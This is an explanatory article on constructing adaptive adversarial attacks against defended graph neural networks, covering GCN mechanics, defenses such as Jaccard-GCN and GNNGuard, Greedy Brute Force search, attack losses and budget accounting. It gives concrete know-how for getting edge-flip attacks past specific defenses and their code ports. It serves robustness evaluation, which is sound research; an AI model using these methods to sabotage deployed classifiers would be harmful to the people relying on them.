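# Constructing adaptive attacks against defended graph neural networks

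## Graph classifiers, their defenses and what makes an attack adaptive

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies the nodes of a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbors. It can sort the papers in a citation network by topic or the accounts in a social network by type. Because its predictions depend on the links, an attacker can change the predictions by adding or removing a few links. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses against such attacks, but have mostly tested them with attacks that ignore the defense. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the model and its defense. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) built adaptive attacks against seven popular defenses in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, and much of what is known about constructing such attacks comes from that study.

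### Node classification and the GCN layer

In the citation graphs used as standard test data, each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and each feature records whether a particular word occurs in the paper. The version of the Cora ML graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues used has 2,485 papers, 5,069 links, 1,433 word features and seven topics. They trained each model on the topics of 10% of the papers and tested it on 80%. The links help a model predict a paper's topic because papers tend to cite others on the same subject. About 80% of the links in Cora ML join two papers with the same topic.

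Two matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix *A* has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Citations have a direction, but researchers usually ignore it, which makes *A* symmetric. The feature matrix *X* has a row for every node and a column for every word.

The most widely used GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One GCN layer computes

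$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,D^{-1/2}$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current description of every node, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. Adding the identity matrix *I* links each node to itself, so its own features are included. *D* is a diagonal matrix whose entry $d_i$ is the number of links of node *i* plus one. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the trainable weights, and σ is a nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. Normalizing with *D* gives the link between nodes *i* and *j* the weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, so a neighbor with many links contributes less.

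A graph of four papers is enough to show this at work. Suppose there are two words, "protein" and "compiler", and two topics, biology and computing. Paper 1 is a biology paper that contains both words. Papers 2 and 3 contain only "protein", and paper 4 contains only "compiler". Papers 1 and 2 share a link, as do papers 2 and 3, while paper 4 has none:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

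We set *W* to the identity matrix to keep the arithmetic short, so the first output is the biology score and the second is the computing score. Paper 1 has $d_1 = 2$ and paper 2 has $d_2 = 3$. The biology score of paper 1 is $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.91$ and its computing score is 0.5, so the layer classifies it correctly.

Now an attacker adds a link between papers 1 and 4, which raises $d_1$ to 3 and $d_4$ to 2. The biology score falls to $1/3 + 1/3 \approx 0.67$ and the computing score rises to $1/3 + 1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.74$. The predicted topic of paper 1 changes from biology to computing, though its text is unchanged. The normalization helps the attacker here. Because paper 4 has few links, the new link to it carries more weight (0.41) than the link to the better-connected paper 2 (0.33).

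A real GCN usually stacks two such layers and turns the final scores into probabilities, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away. It relies heavily on the links. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compared a two-layer GCN with a two-layer network that ignores the graph, and accuracy was 0.80 with the links and 0.56 without them. The undefended GCN is the baseline that every defense has to beat.

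### What the attacker may change and when

The basic move is an edge flip, which adds a link that is absent or removes one that is present. The budget Δ is the largest number of flips the attacker may make. Since *A* is symmetric, each flip changes two entries, as adding the link between papers 1 and 4 changed both $A_{14}$ and $A_{41}$. The set of graphs within the attacker's reach is therefore

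$$\Phi(A) = \{A' : \|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta\}$$

where $A'$ is a symmetric matrix of zeros and ones and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. An attacker could also alter the features, but nearly all of the published defenses concern links.

The set is enormous even for small budgets. Cora ML has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, and the attacker may flip the edge between any pair. A budget of two flips already allows nearly five trillion combinations. Trying them all is infeasible, so the search needs guidance, usually from gradients.

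A local attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set with a single modified graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of attacks on GNNs for graphs with node features. Its method, Nettack, is a local attack that can also mislead the classifier about a node by changing other nodes, without touching that node's own links or features. Metattack, from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), was the first global poisoning attack.

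The other distinction is one of timing. A poisoning attack changes the graph before the model trains on it. Write $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters θ, *y* for the true labels, $\ell_{\text{train}}$ for the loss that training minimizes and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ for the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A', X), y\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A', X), y\right)$$

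There is one optimization inside another here. Every candidate graph $A'$ leads to a differently trained model, and the attacker has to anticipate the result of that training. An evasion attack changes the graph after training has finished. The maximization stays the same, but the parameters come from the clean graph,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(A, X), y\right)$$

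and remain fixed while the attacker searches. This makes evasion the easier problem.

Whether evasion or poisoning is more realistic depends on how people use the model. In the standard citation task, the test papers and their links are already in the graph during training, and only their labels are hidden. Zügner and colleagues argued that attacking a fixed model is unrealistic here, because changing the graph also changes the training data. Evasion matters more when a trained model has to classify nodes that arrive later. The 2022 study tested every defense against local and global attacks, each as both evasion and poisoning.

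Finally, attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the data, the model and its parameters, including every defensive measure. Nettack and Metattack need less knowledge. They search for harmful flips on a surrogate, a simplified GCN that the attacker trains, and then apply the modified graph to the real target. Reusing a perturbation unchanged on a different model is called a transfer attack. If the target has a defense and the surrogate has none, the attack is not adaptive, because the search does not take the defense into account.

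### Seven defenses

Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked defenses that modify the input graph, the training procedure, or the way the layers combine neighbors.

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jaccard-GCN, which deletes suspicious links before training. It computes the Jaccard similarity of each pair of linked papers (the number of words found in both, divided by the number found in at least one) and drops the link if the similarity is below a threshold. The idea came from observing existing attacks. In one example on Cora ML, Nettack removed a link between the target paper and one with similarity 0.113, and added links from the target to two papers that shared no words with it.

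SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the strongest patterns in the matrix and discards the fine detail. This defense, too, is based on a finding about Nettack. As *DefenseVGAE* (2020) summarizes it, Nettack's changes appear mainly in the detail that the approximation discards. ProGNN, introduced in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), learns a cleaned-up graph and the GNN's parameters at the same time. Extra terms in its loss favor a graph that stays close to the original, has few links and low rank, and connects nodes with similar features.

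Of the seven defenses, only GRAND works mainly through training. It zeroes out the features of randomly chosen nodes, spreads the remaining features along the edges, and penalizes the model when different random versions of the same data lead to different predictions.

The remaining three defenses change the layers. Before each layer, GNNGuard (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) compares the current descriptions of linked nodes, gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes and cuts links below a threshold. RGCN describes each node with a Gaussian distribution, rather than the single vector a GCN uses, and reduces the influence of features with high variance. Soft-Median-GDC first recomputes the links with a version of the PageRank algorithm and keeps the 64 strongest for each node. It then replaces the GCN's weighted average with a smooth approximation of the median, which limits how much a few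 unusual neighbors can shift the result.

These methods looked effective in their original evaluations. Zhang and Zitnik, for example, reported that GNNGuard raised accuracy by 22.6% on average, compared with no defense, under attacks that reach the target node through other nodes.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The robustness of a model at budget Δ is its accuracy on the worst graph within the attacker's reach:

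$$R(\Delta) = \min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \text{accuracy}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A', X)\right)$$

An actual attack finds a graph in Φ(*A*), but not necessarily the worst one. The accuracy measured on that graph is therefore at least *R*(Δ) and may be much higher. This makes every attack's result an upper bound on robustness, which is looser when the attack is weaker.

In the four-paper example, suppose an attacker with a budget of one flip tries only removing the link between papers 2 and 3 or adding one between 2 and 4. Paper 1 keeps its correct label both times, but it would be wrong to conclude that it is robust, because flipping the link between papers 1 and 4 changes its label. The same mistake happens on a larger scale when Jaccard-GCN is tested on graphs that Nettack produced against an ordinary GCN. Many of the added links join dissimilar papers, so the filter removes them. An attacker who knows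 about the filter searches only for links that will survive it, and the earlier test is weak evidence of how well the defense resists that attacker.

A mathematical proof, or certificate, can give a lower bound on robustness, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that proofs are much harder to obtain in practice. For most defenses, the only evidence of robustness comes from attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while its designers have to show that no attack succeeds.

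### How image classification learned this

Researchers studying image classifiers met the problem several years earlier. Their attacks make changes to a picture that are too small to notice but cause the classifier to misclassify it. One early defense, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but in 2016 Carlini and Wagner presented new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time.

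A year later Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated images, using attacks tailored to each. One method added a "manipulated" class to the classifier. On images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the attacks designed without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack algorithm directly at the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger.

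Athalye and colleagues then studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. An attacker normally uses the gradient of the loss to find which small changes to an image increase the loss most, and these defenses made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless. The attacker's search then failed, even though images that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found ways around this and broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially. The designers of one defense had built an attack specifically for it, which lowered accuracy only to 50%. The new attack lowered accuracy to 0% with changes of the same size.

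By 2020 nearly all new image defenses came with an adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen recent defenses, most of which had already withstood their designers' own adaptive attacks. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without working out what the new defense required. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

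### The same question for graphs

Graph researchers largely missed this development. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 defenses published at major conferences and in journals into categories and found that virtually none had faced an adaptive attack. SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC were exceptions. Their designers had tested both adaptively, though stronger attacks later lowered their robustness further. From each category they tested, Mujkanovic and colleagues took one defense, usually the most cited, or two where the category held two popular methods built on different principles. They chose these seven defenses before running any experiments, so they did not pick them for being easy to break. Most were little or no more robust than an undefended GCN. The study left out the ten defenses based on robust training, such as training on attacked graphs, partly because a proper poisoning attack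 on them would take a great deal of computation.

The study also produced a collection of modified graphs for a first check of new defenses, about 2,700 of them according to *GPromptShield* (2026).

Adaptive evaluation is still not routine. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 453,000 experiments on attacks and defenses for GNNs, and cites the warning from 2022. The experiments included a version of one gradient-based attack that optimizes directly against the defended model, which made only a marginal difference. But running a standard attack on the defended model is the minimal form of adaptive attack, and it may well be weak if the defense blocks the gradients. The researchers excluded attacks designed to get around a defense's core mechanism because, they argue, in practice neither attacker nor defender knows the other's method.

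That is a reasonable position for judging how a deployed system would fare against a typical attacker, and Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that non-adaptive attacks are relevant to security for this reason. But testing with non-adaptive attacks cannot establish that a defense makes the model itself more robust, because the worst graph in Φ(*A*) is the same whether or not today's attackers know how to find it.

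## Inspecting a defense and probing it without gradients

Most attacks choose which links to change by their gradient, which estimates how much the attacker's loss would change if a link's weight changed slightly. A defense can ruin that estimate without making the predictions more stable, as several of the image defenses did. An attacker facing a new defense therefore starts by tracing the computation from the adjacency matrix *A* to the predicted label and noting every step that damages the gradient, then runs a simple attack that needs no gradients.

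### Following the graph through the defense

The gradient is zero if small changes to a link don't affect the output, and unstable if they change it enormously. It is random if the defense makes a new random choice on every run. It is missing if the software does not record a step and so cannot work backwards from the output to the link.

In the four-paper graph, papers 2 and 4 share no words, so the Jaccard filter deletes any link between them. To get a gradient, the attacker can let links take values between 0 and 1 (a relaxation). The filter deletes a link of weight 0.3 between these papers just as it deletes a full link, so the gradient is zero. This zero is accurate because adding the link has no effect, and the attacker can rule out the pair. Zero gradients in GNNGuard are less reliable. Its second layer compares descriptions that already depend on the graph, so flipping some other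 link may lift a pair above the threshold, and the zero gradient does not reflect this possibility.

| Type of step | Defense | What happens to the gradient of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Jaccard-GCN | Zero for pairs below the similarity threshold; missing if the filter runs outside the software that computes gradients |
| Preprocessing | SVD-GCN | Unstable where two patterns in the matrix are almost equally strong; missing if a separate numerical library computes the approximation |
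| Learned graph structure | ProGNN | Missing after training, because the model predicts from the graph it has learned; before that, the path runs through many training steps, with zeros where the method clips entries |
| Edge reweighting | GNNGuard | Zero below the threshold; missing in code that computes similarities outside the gradient software |
| Robust aggregation | Soft-Median-GDC | Zero for links outside the 64 strongest; close to zero for neighbors far from the median |
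| Robust aggregation | RGCN | Random where the model samples from its Gaussians; small for neighbors with high variance |
| Random augmentation | GRAND | Random during training; the model drops no features when it predicts |

A numerical check helps to confirm such an inventory. The attacker flips a few dozen links one at a time and compares the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicted. The attacker also needs to run the same check on an undefended GCN for comparison, because gradients are a rough guide even there. Zügner and colleagues plotted predicted against actual changes for a simplified GCN with no defense and found that the gradients often approximated the changes badly, and in some examples had the wrong sign. A link is either present or absent, so the gradient computed in one state may be a poor guide to the loss in the other.

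### Reading the code as well as the paper

The equations in a paper are not always the defense that produced its results. GNNGuard shows how far the two can drift apart. As Zhang and Zitnik define it, the method computes the cosine similarity of two linked nodes and rescales the similarities around each node into weights $\alpha_{uv}$. A small trained function of $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ then decides whether to cut the link. Finally, each layer *k* keeps some memory of the previous one:

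$$\omega^{k}_{uv} = \beta\,\omega^{k-1}_{uv} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}^{k}_{uv}$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}$ is the weight after cutting, β is a trained number between 0 and 1, and ω is the weight the layer uses.

The released code differs from the paper, and ports in other libraries keep the differences. The port in GRB, the Graph Robustness Benchmark, turns off the trained cutting function by default. It instead cuts every link whose raw cosine similarity is below 0.1, and it has no memory between layers. AutoGL, a library for automated machine learning on graphs, uses the same cut, and its line for the memory is commented out. In both ports, a link that fails the test in the first layer is removed permanently. With the paper's memory, a link that passed in the first layer but failed in the second would still carry some weight. Without it, the attacker needs links that pass in both layers.

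Both ports also apply an exponential to the surviving weights, which the paper's equations don't include. This changes weights of 0.1 and 0.5 to about 1.11 and 1.65, reducing the ratio between them from 5 to about 1.5. A link that barely clears the threshold therefore counts about two-thirds as much as a link to a close match. Two papers with 50 words each can clear the threshold by sharing six words, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.12.

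Both ports lack the gradient because they compute the similarities in NumPy, a numerical library that doesn't track gradients. The defense's optional cutting function in GRB is meant to be trained, but its decisions also pass through NumPy, so training can never adjust it. A third port, in the library GreatX, computes the similarities in software that supports gradients, but it ignores any link weights the user supplies. Changing a link's weight from 1 to 0.5 has no effect there, so an attack that relies on relaxed links would run without an error but gain no information about which links to change.

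Default settings also need checking. AutoGL's training function leaves the similarity weighting off unless the caller enables it, and without it the model is an ordinary GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that the reference code for RGCN also differs slightly from *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, the 2019 paper that introduced RGCN. The attacker should normally target the code, since it produced the published accuracy, and report any difference that matters.

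### Nettack and the budget it wastes

Nettack is the obvious attack to try first. It is fast, it needs no gradients to choose links, and the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues still included it in 2026. Its speed comes from removing the nonlinear function between the two layers of a GCN. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the scores of all nodes are simply

$$\hat{A}^2 X W$$

For a target node $v_0$ with original class $c_{\text{old}}$, Nettack tries to maximize

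$$\max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}} \left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v_0 c} - \left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}}$$

which becomes positive when the simplified model misclassifies the target. The attack scores every permitted flip by this quantity, makes the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. Since *XW* stays fixed, only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ matters, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of it in constant time. Each score is exact for the simplified model. The original version also rejects flips that would visibly distort the distribution of link counts, a restriction that is not part of Φ(*A*).

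This works very well against undefended models. Nettack, with a budget equal to the target's number of links plus two, reduced the share of correctly classified targets on Cora ML from 90% to 1%, measured after the GCN was retrained on the modified graph. Adding random links to nodes of other classes left 61% correct. A simple gradient attack was nearly as good as Nettack on Cora ML, leaving 3% correct, but much worse on a network of political blogs, where it left 41% correct compared with 6% for Nettack.

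The simplified GCN contains no defense, however, so Nettack uses its budget on links that a filter such as Jaccard-GCN's will delete. The usual way of testing defenses makes this error likely. DeepRobust is a library of graph attacks and defenses, and the example code in its guide, *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples*, loads a graph that Metattack or Nettack has already modified and trains the defense on it.

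An attacker can easily adapt to a fixed filter by excluding the node pairs it would remove and scoring only the rest. Plenty of candidates remain, because the guide sets the Jaccard threshold to 0.03, which two papers with 33 different words between them reach by sharing a single word. Excluding pairs isn't enough against a defense that mixes all the links together, such as SVD-GCN, so Mujkanovic and colleagues reweighted Nettack's scores for it.

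### Greedy Brute Force

A more general remedy is to score each flip on the defended model itself. Greedy Brute Force does this for one target node at a time:

1. Train the defended model on the clean graph and fix its parameters.
2. List every pair of nodes that includes the target or one of its neighbors.
3. Flip one pair, run the complete defense on the resulting graph, including any preprocessing, and record the target's margin (the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class). Undo the flip and go on to the next pair.
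4. Keep the flip that gave the lowest margin.
5. Update the list and repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out.

The four-paper graph is small enough to work through by hand. The target is paper 1, and its only neighbor is paper 2. The margin, which is the biology score minus the computing score, starts at 0.41. The defense in the last column deletes links between papers that share no words.

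| Flip | Margin without defense | Margin with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 1–2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Add 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Add 1–4 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Remove 2–3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add 2–4 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The attack adds the link between papers 1 and 4. These papers share the word "compiler", so the filter keeps the link and the label changes. Adding the link between papers 2 and 4 would slightly lower the margin on the undefended model, but it has no effect with the filter in place. The search finds this without using any information about Jaccard similarity.

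The list in step 2 covers almost every flip that can influence a two-layer GCN's prediction for the target. A link between two more distant nodes affects the target only by changing how the normalization weights a node two steps away. The 2022 study used a version of Cora ML with 2,485 nodes (Zügner and colleagues used a larger one, with 2,810). There, a target with five neighbors gives six nodes that can each pair with 2,484 others. After subtracting the 15 pairs counted twice, choosing a single flip takes 14,889 model evaluations. Each new neighbor adds nearly 2,500 candidates to the next round, so five flips that each link the target to a new node take about 99,000 evaluations. This is feasible for a small model and a sample of targets.

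Testing every candidate flip at each step is not feasible for a global attack, where all 3.1 million node pairs are candidates. With a budget of 5% of the graph's 5,069 links, the search would take about 780 million evaluations. It is also infeasible for poisoning, because the attacker would have to retrain the model for every candidate. The attacker can instead find flips on the fixed model, then retrain on the modified graph and check whether they still work.

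If randomness in the model changes the margin slightly on each run, the lowest of 14,900 margins may be low more because of chance than because of the flip. The attacker should switch off the randomness or average several runs, at least for the leading candidates.

Greedy Brute Force is crude, but it was the most effective local attack on most of the defenses in the 2022 study. In some cases, PGD, a gradient-based search over many links at once, or Nettack did better. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run the brute-force attack on Soft-Median-GDC, where its computational shortcuts fail. PageRank connects the target to nodes many steps away, so the short list of candidates no longer covers most of what matters, and each trial flip requires a new PageRank computation before the model can make a prediction. The defense's designers faced the same computational burden in *Robustness of Graph Neural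 Networks at Scale* (2021), where they could run an adaptive global attack on it only for sufficiently small datasets.

### How much work it takes, and how to read the result

Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated that adapting an attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. The gap makes sense because the Jaccard filter depends only on the words in each paper, so the list of usable links never changes. With SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation, flipping one link can alter the whole matrix. The team included one of Nettack's creators, so newcomers will probably take longer. Still, it is reasonable to expect anyone proposing a new filter to spend half an hour on such a test. In 2020, a reviewer of Zhang and Zitnik's GNNGuard paper listed the lack of any test against an adaptive attacker among its main weaknesses, and offered to raise the score if GNNGuard survived one.

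A successful probe proves that, for that target and model, some graph within the budget changes the label. It can also reveal a problem with the gradients. If brute force finds a harmful flip that a gradient attack on the same model misses, the gradient attack is failing to find harmful graphs that exist. But one broken target does not make the defense useless. An undefended GCN might have failed after one flip where the defended model needed four, so the two models have to be compared on many targets. Success against a fixed model also does not show whether the attack would still work after retraining.

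A failed probe shows much less, because greedy search never accepts a flip that helps only in combination with others. Suppose a model took the exact median of its neighbors' values, and the target had five neighbors with the value 1. Adding up to four neighbors with the value 0 would leave the median at 1, so the search would have nothing to guide it, even though adding six would bring the median down to 0. Soft-Median-GDC smooths the median, which weakens this effect, but greedy methods may still do poorly. In the 2021 experiments, greedy gradient attacks did worse than PGD on Soft-Median-GDC and on a GCN with the same PageRank step, but about as well on other models, and sometimes better.

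*RGDM* (2026) proposes a defense that adds synthetic structure to the training graph. In its adaptive test, Metattack modifies the final training graph after the defense has added that structure, with a budget of 25%. The defense still improved accuracy on every dataset, and the paper appropriately limits its conclusion to the attacks and budget tested.

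## Choosing the attack loss and the budget

Greedy Brute Force ranks flips by the margin of a single target. An attack on the whole test set also needs a score for ranking flips. Accuracy is poorly suited to a gradient-based search because it changes only when a predicted label changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore maximizes a smoother quantity, called the attack loss. Many attacks reuse cross-entropy, the loss used to train the model, but this can waste much of the budget.

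### Four losses and a test of consistency

A GNN gives each node a score $z_c$ for every class *c*, known as a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_c$ that add up to 1. Let *y* be the node's true class and let *m* be the margin in logits:

$$m = z_y - \max_{c \ne y} z_c$$

The four common attack losses are then as follows. The attacker tries to make each of them as large as possible.

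| Loss | Formula for one node |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ |
| Logit margin | $-m$ |
| Tanh logit margin | $-\tanh(m)$ |
| Probability margin | $\max_{c \ne y} p_c - p_y$ |

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Several of the image defenses they broke had passed tests that used an inconsistent loss. Such a test can miss a successful attack even with a perfect optimizer, because the input with the highest loss may still be classified correctly.

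With more than two classes, cross-entropy is an inconsistent measure of attack success even for a single node. Suppose a paper has three possible topics, and under one modified graph the model gives the true topic a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.45 and 0.15. The model misclassifies the paper, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. Under another modified graph, the model gives the true topic 0.35 and the others 0.33 and 0.32. The cross-entropy is higher, at 1.05, but the model classifies the paper correctly. With the seven topics of Cora ML, a paper with a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 1.95 may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

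The logit margin avoids this problem because it is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the node, so Mujkanovic and colleagues used it for local attacks.

### Why a global attack needs a different loss

A global attack sums the loss over many nodes, so a loss that works for attacking one node can make the attack use its budget on the wrong nodes. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker must choose between two flips. Flip A lowers the true-class probability of an already misclassified node from 0.10 to 0.001. Flip B lowers that of another node from 0.52 to 0.48. Only flip B lowers accuracy, because it takes a correctly classified node below 0.5.

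| Loss | Rise from flip A | Rise from flip B | Preferred flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.61 | 0.08 | A |
| Logit margin | 4.71 | 0.16 | A |
| Probability margin | 0.20 | 0.08 | A |
| Tanh logit margin | 0.02 | 0.16 | B |

The hyperbolic tangent is steep around zero and flat far from it, so the attack gains a lot by pushing a node across the decision boundary and almost nothing by pushing a misclassified node further past it.

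The probability margin also levels off, but more slowly. With two classes it equals $-\tanh(m/2)$, the same curve stretched to twice the width. If flip A had started from a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.10, it would have raised the probability margin by only 0.04, less than flip B. It would still have raised cross-entropy by much more than flip B.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, which introduced the tanh logit margin for this purpose, shows this waste in real attacks. On small budgets, cross-entropy often rose while accuracy stayed the same. In some runs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level as the loss kept rising. The effect was clearest in a one-layer GCN on a directed graph, where each changed link affects exactly one node. It was weaker with two layers and undirected links, where each changed link affects many nodes.

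The 2021 experiments included losses that ignore misclassified nodes, based on both cross-entropy and the logit margin. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN on Cora ML after an attack on 5% of the links. Its accuracy before the attack was 0.827. The greedy attack commits to flips one at a time, whereas PGD adjusts the weights of many candidate flips together.

| Loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
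|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Cross-entropy, correctly classified nodes only | 0.713 | 0.760 |
| Logit margin | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| Logit margin, correctly classified nodes only | 0.757 | 0.784 |
| Tanh logit margin | 0.717 | 0.726 |

Restricting cross-entropy to correctly classified nodes doubled the damage from the greedy attack but barely helped PGD, probably because PGD keeps shrinking the weights of all its flips to stay within the budget. Once a node is misclassified, the restricted loss provides no gradient to maintain the flips responsible, so they lose weight and the node's correct label returns. The tanh logit margin is still steep just past the boundary, so PGD keeps pushing the node until it is a safe distance away. A further weakness of the restricted logit margin is that it counts progress on a very confident node as much as on one close to the boundary, so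 the attack can spend its budget on nodes that never change their label.

The ranking is less clear for transfer attacks. In the same experiments, PGD perturbations found on an undefended GCN did more damage to Soft-Median-GDC when they were optimized with cross-entropy than with the tanh logit margin. At a budget of 25%, accuracy was 0.684 with cross-entropy and 0.716 with the tanh margin. This is plausibly because the tanh loss gives little reason to perturb a node's classification further once the undefended model is wrong by a safe margin, while a more robust model needs a stronger perturbation.

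An adaptive attack avoids this problem because it computes the loss on the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared losses for global attacks on all seven defenses and the undefended GCN, and found that the tanh logit margin and the probability margin were the best in almost all cases. The probability margin's success depends on how many nodes fall in the range where the two curves differ, which is why it can do well despite the example above.

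*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) addresses the waste without changing the shape of the loss. It evens out the nodes' contributions to the gradient so that low-confidence nodes no longer dominate it. This is only a partial remedy, because a misclassified node then counts as much as one that is about to change its label.

A search that needs no gradients can use accuracy itself as the objective. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) start with a population of random sets of flips, keep the sets that lower accuracy most, and combine and mutate them to produce the next generation. They also tried cross-entropy, which used the budget poorly, and a margin loss, which did better, but accuracy worked best. Their attack lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, which already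 used the tanh logit margin, so they attribute part of the gain to the search rather than the loss. Accuracy is less useful for a local attack, because with one target it shows no progress until the label changes.

Even the tanh logit margin is only a stand-in for accuracy. A flip that lowers a node's true-class probability from 0.73 to 0.52 raises the loss by 0.68, four times as much as flip B, without changing any predicted label. The flip helps if the attacker has enough budget left to get the node misclassified, and is wasted otherwise. An evaluation should therefore use the loss to guide the search, then judge each finished graph by the model's accuracy on it.

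### Adding a defense's own terms to the loss

Some defenses score a graph or a prediction for suspicious features. A detector rejects inputs with a high score, and a defense such as ProGNN includes penalties in its training loss that favor graphs with certain properties. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that the attacker can add the same terms to the attack loss. If *s* is the defense's score, with high values meaning suspicious, the problem becomes

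$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}(A') - \lambda\, s(A')$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. ProGNN's penalty on links between dissimilar nodes, for example, depends on the squared difference between their features. In the four-paper graph, and ignoring normalization, that difference is 1 for papers 1 and 4, which disagree on one word, and 2 for papers 2 and 4, which disagree on both. Adding the penalty to the attack loss makes the link between papers 1 and 4 more attractive, and this is the link most likely to survive the defense.

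The attacker has to try several values of λ, the weight on the extra term, and run a new search for each. If λ is too small, the defense detects the attack, and if it is too large, the search finds graphs that pass the defense but don't fool the model. The gradients of the two terms may also point in opposite directions and stall the search. For a detector with a fixed threshold, it helps to penalize only the part of the score above the threshold, so that the search doesn't use budget to lower the score more than necessary. A fixed filter such as Jaccard-GCN's needs no penalty, since the attacker already excludes the links the filter would delete.

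Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding terms to the loss unless they are necessary, and one of their attacks shows how a better objective can largely replace them. The defense it targeted compared an image's class scores with those of noisy copies and rejected the image if they differed too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks that maximized cross-entropy failed because they made the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong class, while those that looked for the smallest change failed because they stopped so close to the decision boundary that noise altered the label.

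Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When they also optimized the match over noisy copies of each image, the detector caught none.

*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) reports a detector that held up against an adaptive attacker. But when an attack with a penalty fails, that is convincing evidence of robustness only if the attacker tried a range of penalty weights and the same attack succeeds without the penalty.

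### Setting the budget

Researchers usually state a global budget as a share of the graph's links. Cora ML has 5,069 links, so a 5% budget allows 253 flips. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested global budgets of up to 15%, or 760 flips. For their main comparison, they used 5% for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning.

The same percentage can mean different things, however. Akhondzadeh and colleagues count only links with at least one end at a node under attack, which gives a smaller budget than counting every link. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* counts all links, but on a large citation graph called arXiv it attacks only the 29% of nodes in the test set, so the budget per attacked node is about four times as large as on its smaller graphs. Above a budget of 7.5% on arXiv, a loss that concentrates on confidently classified nodes slightly outperformed the tanh logit margin, probably because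 the larger budget per node let the attack change the predictions for these difficult nodes. An evaluation should give the number of links flipped and the number of nodes under attack along with the percentage.

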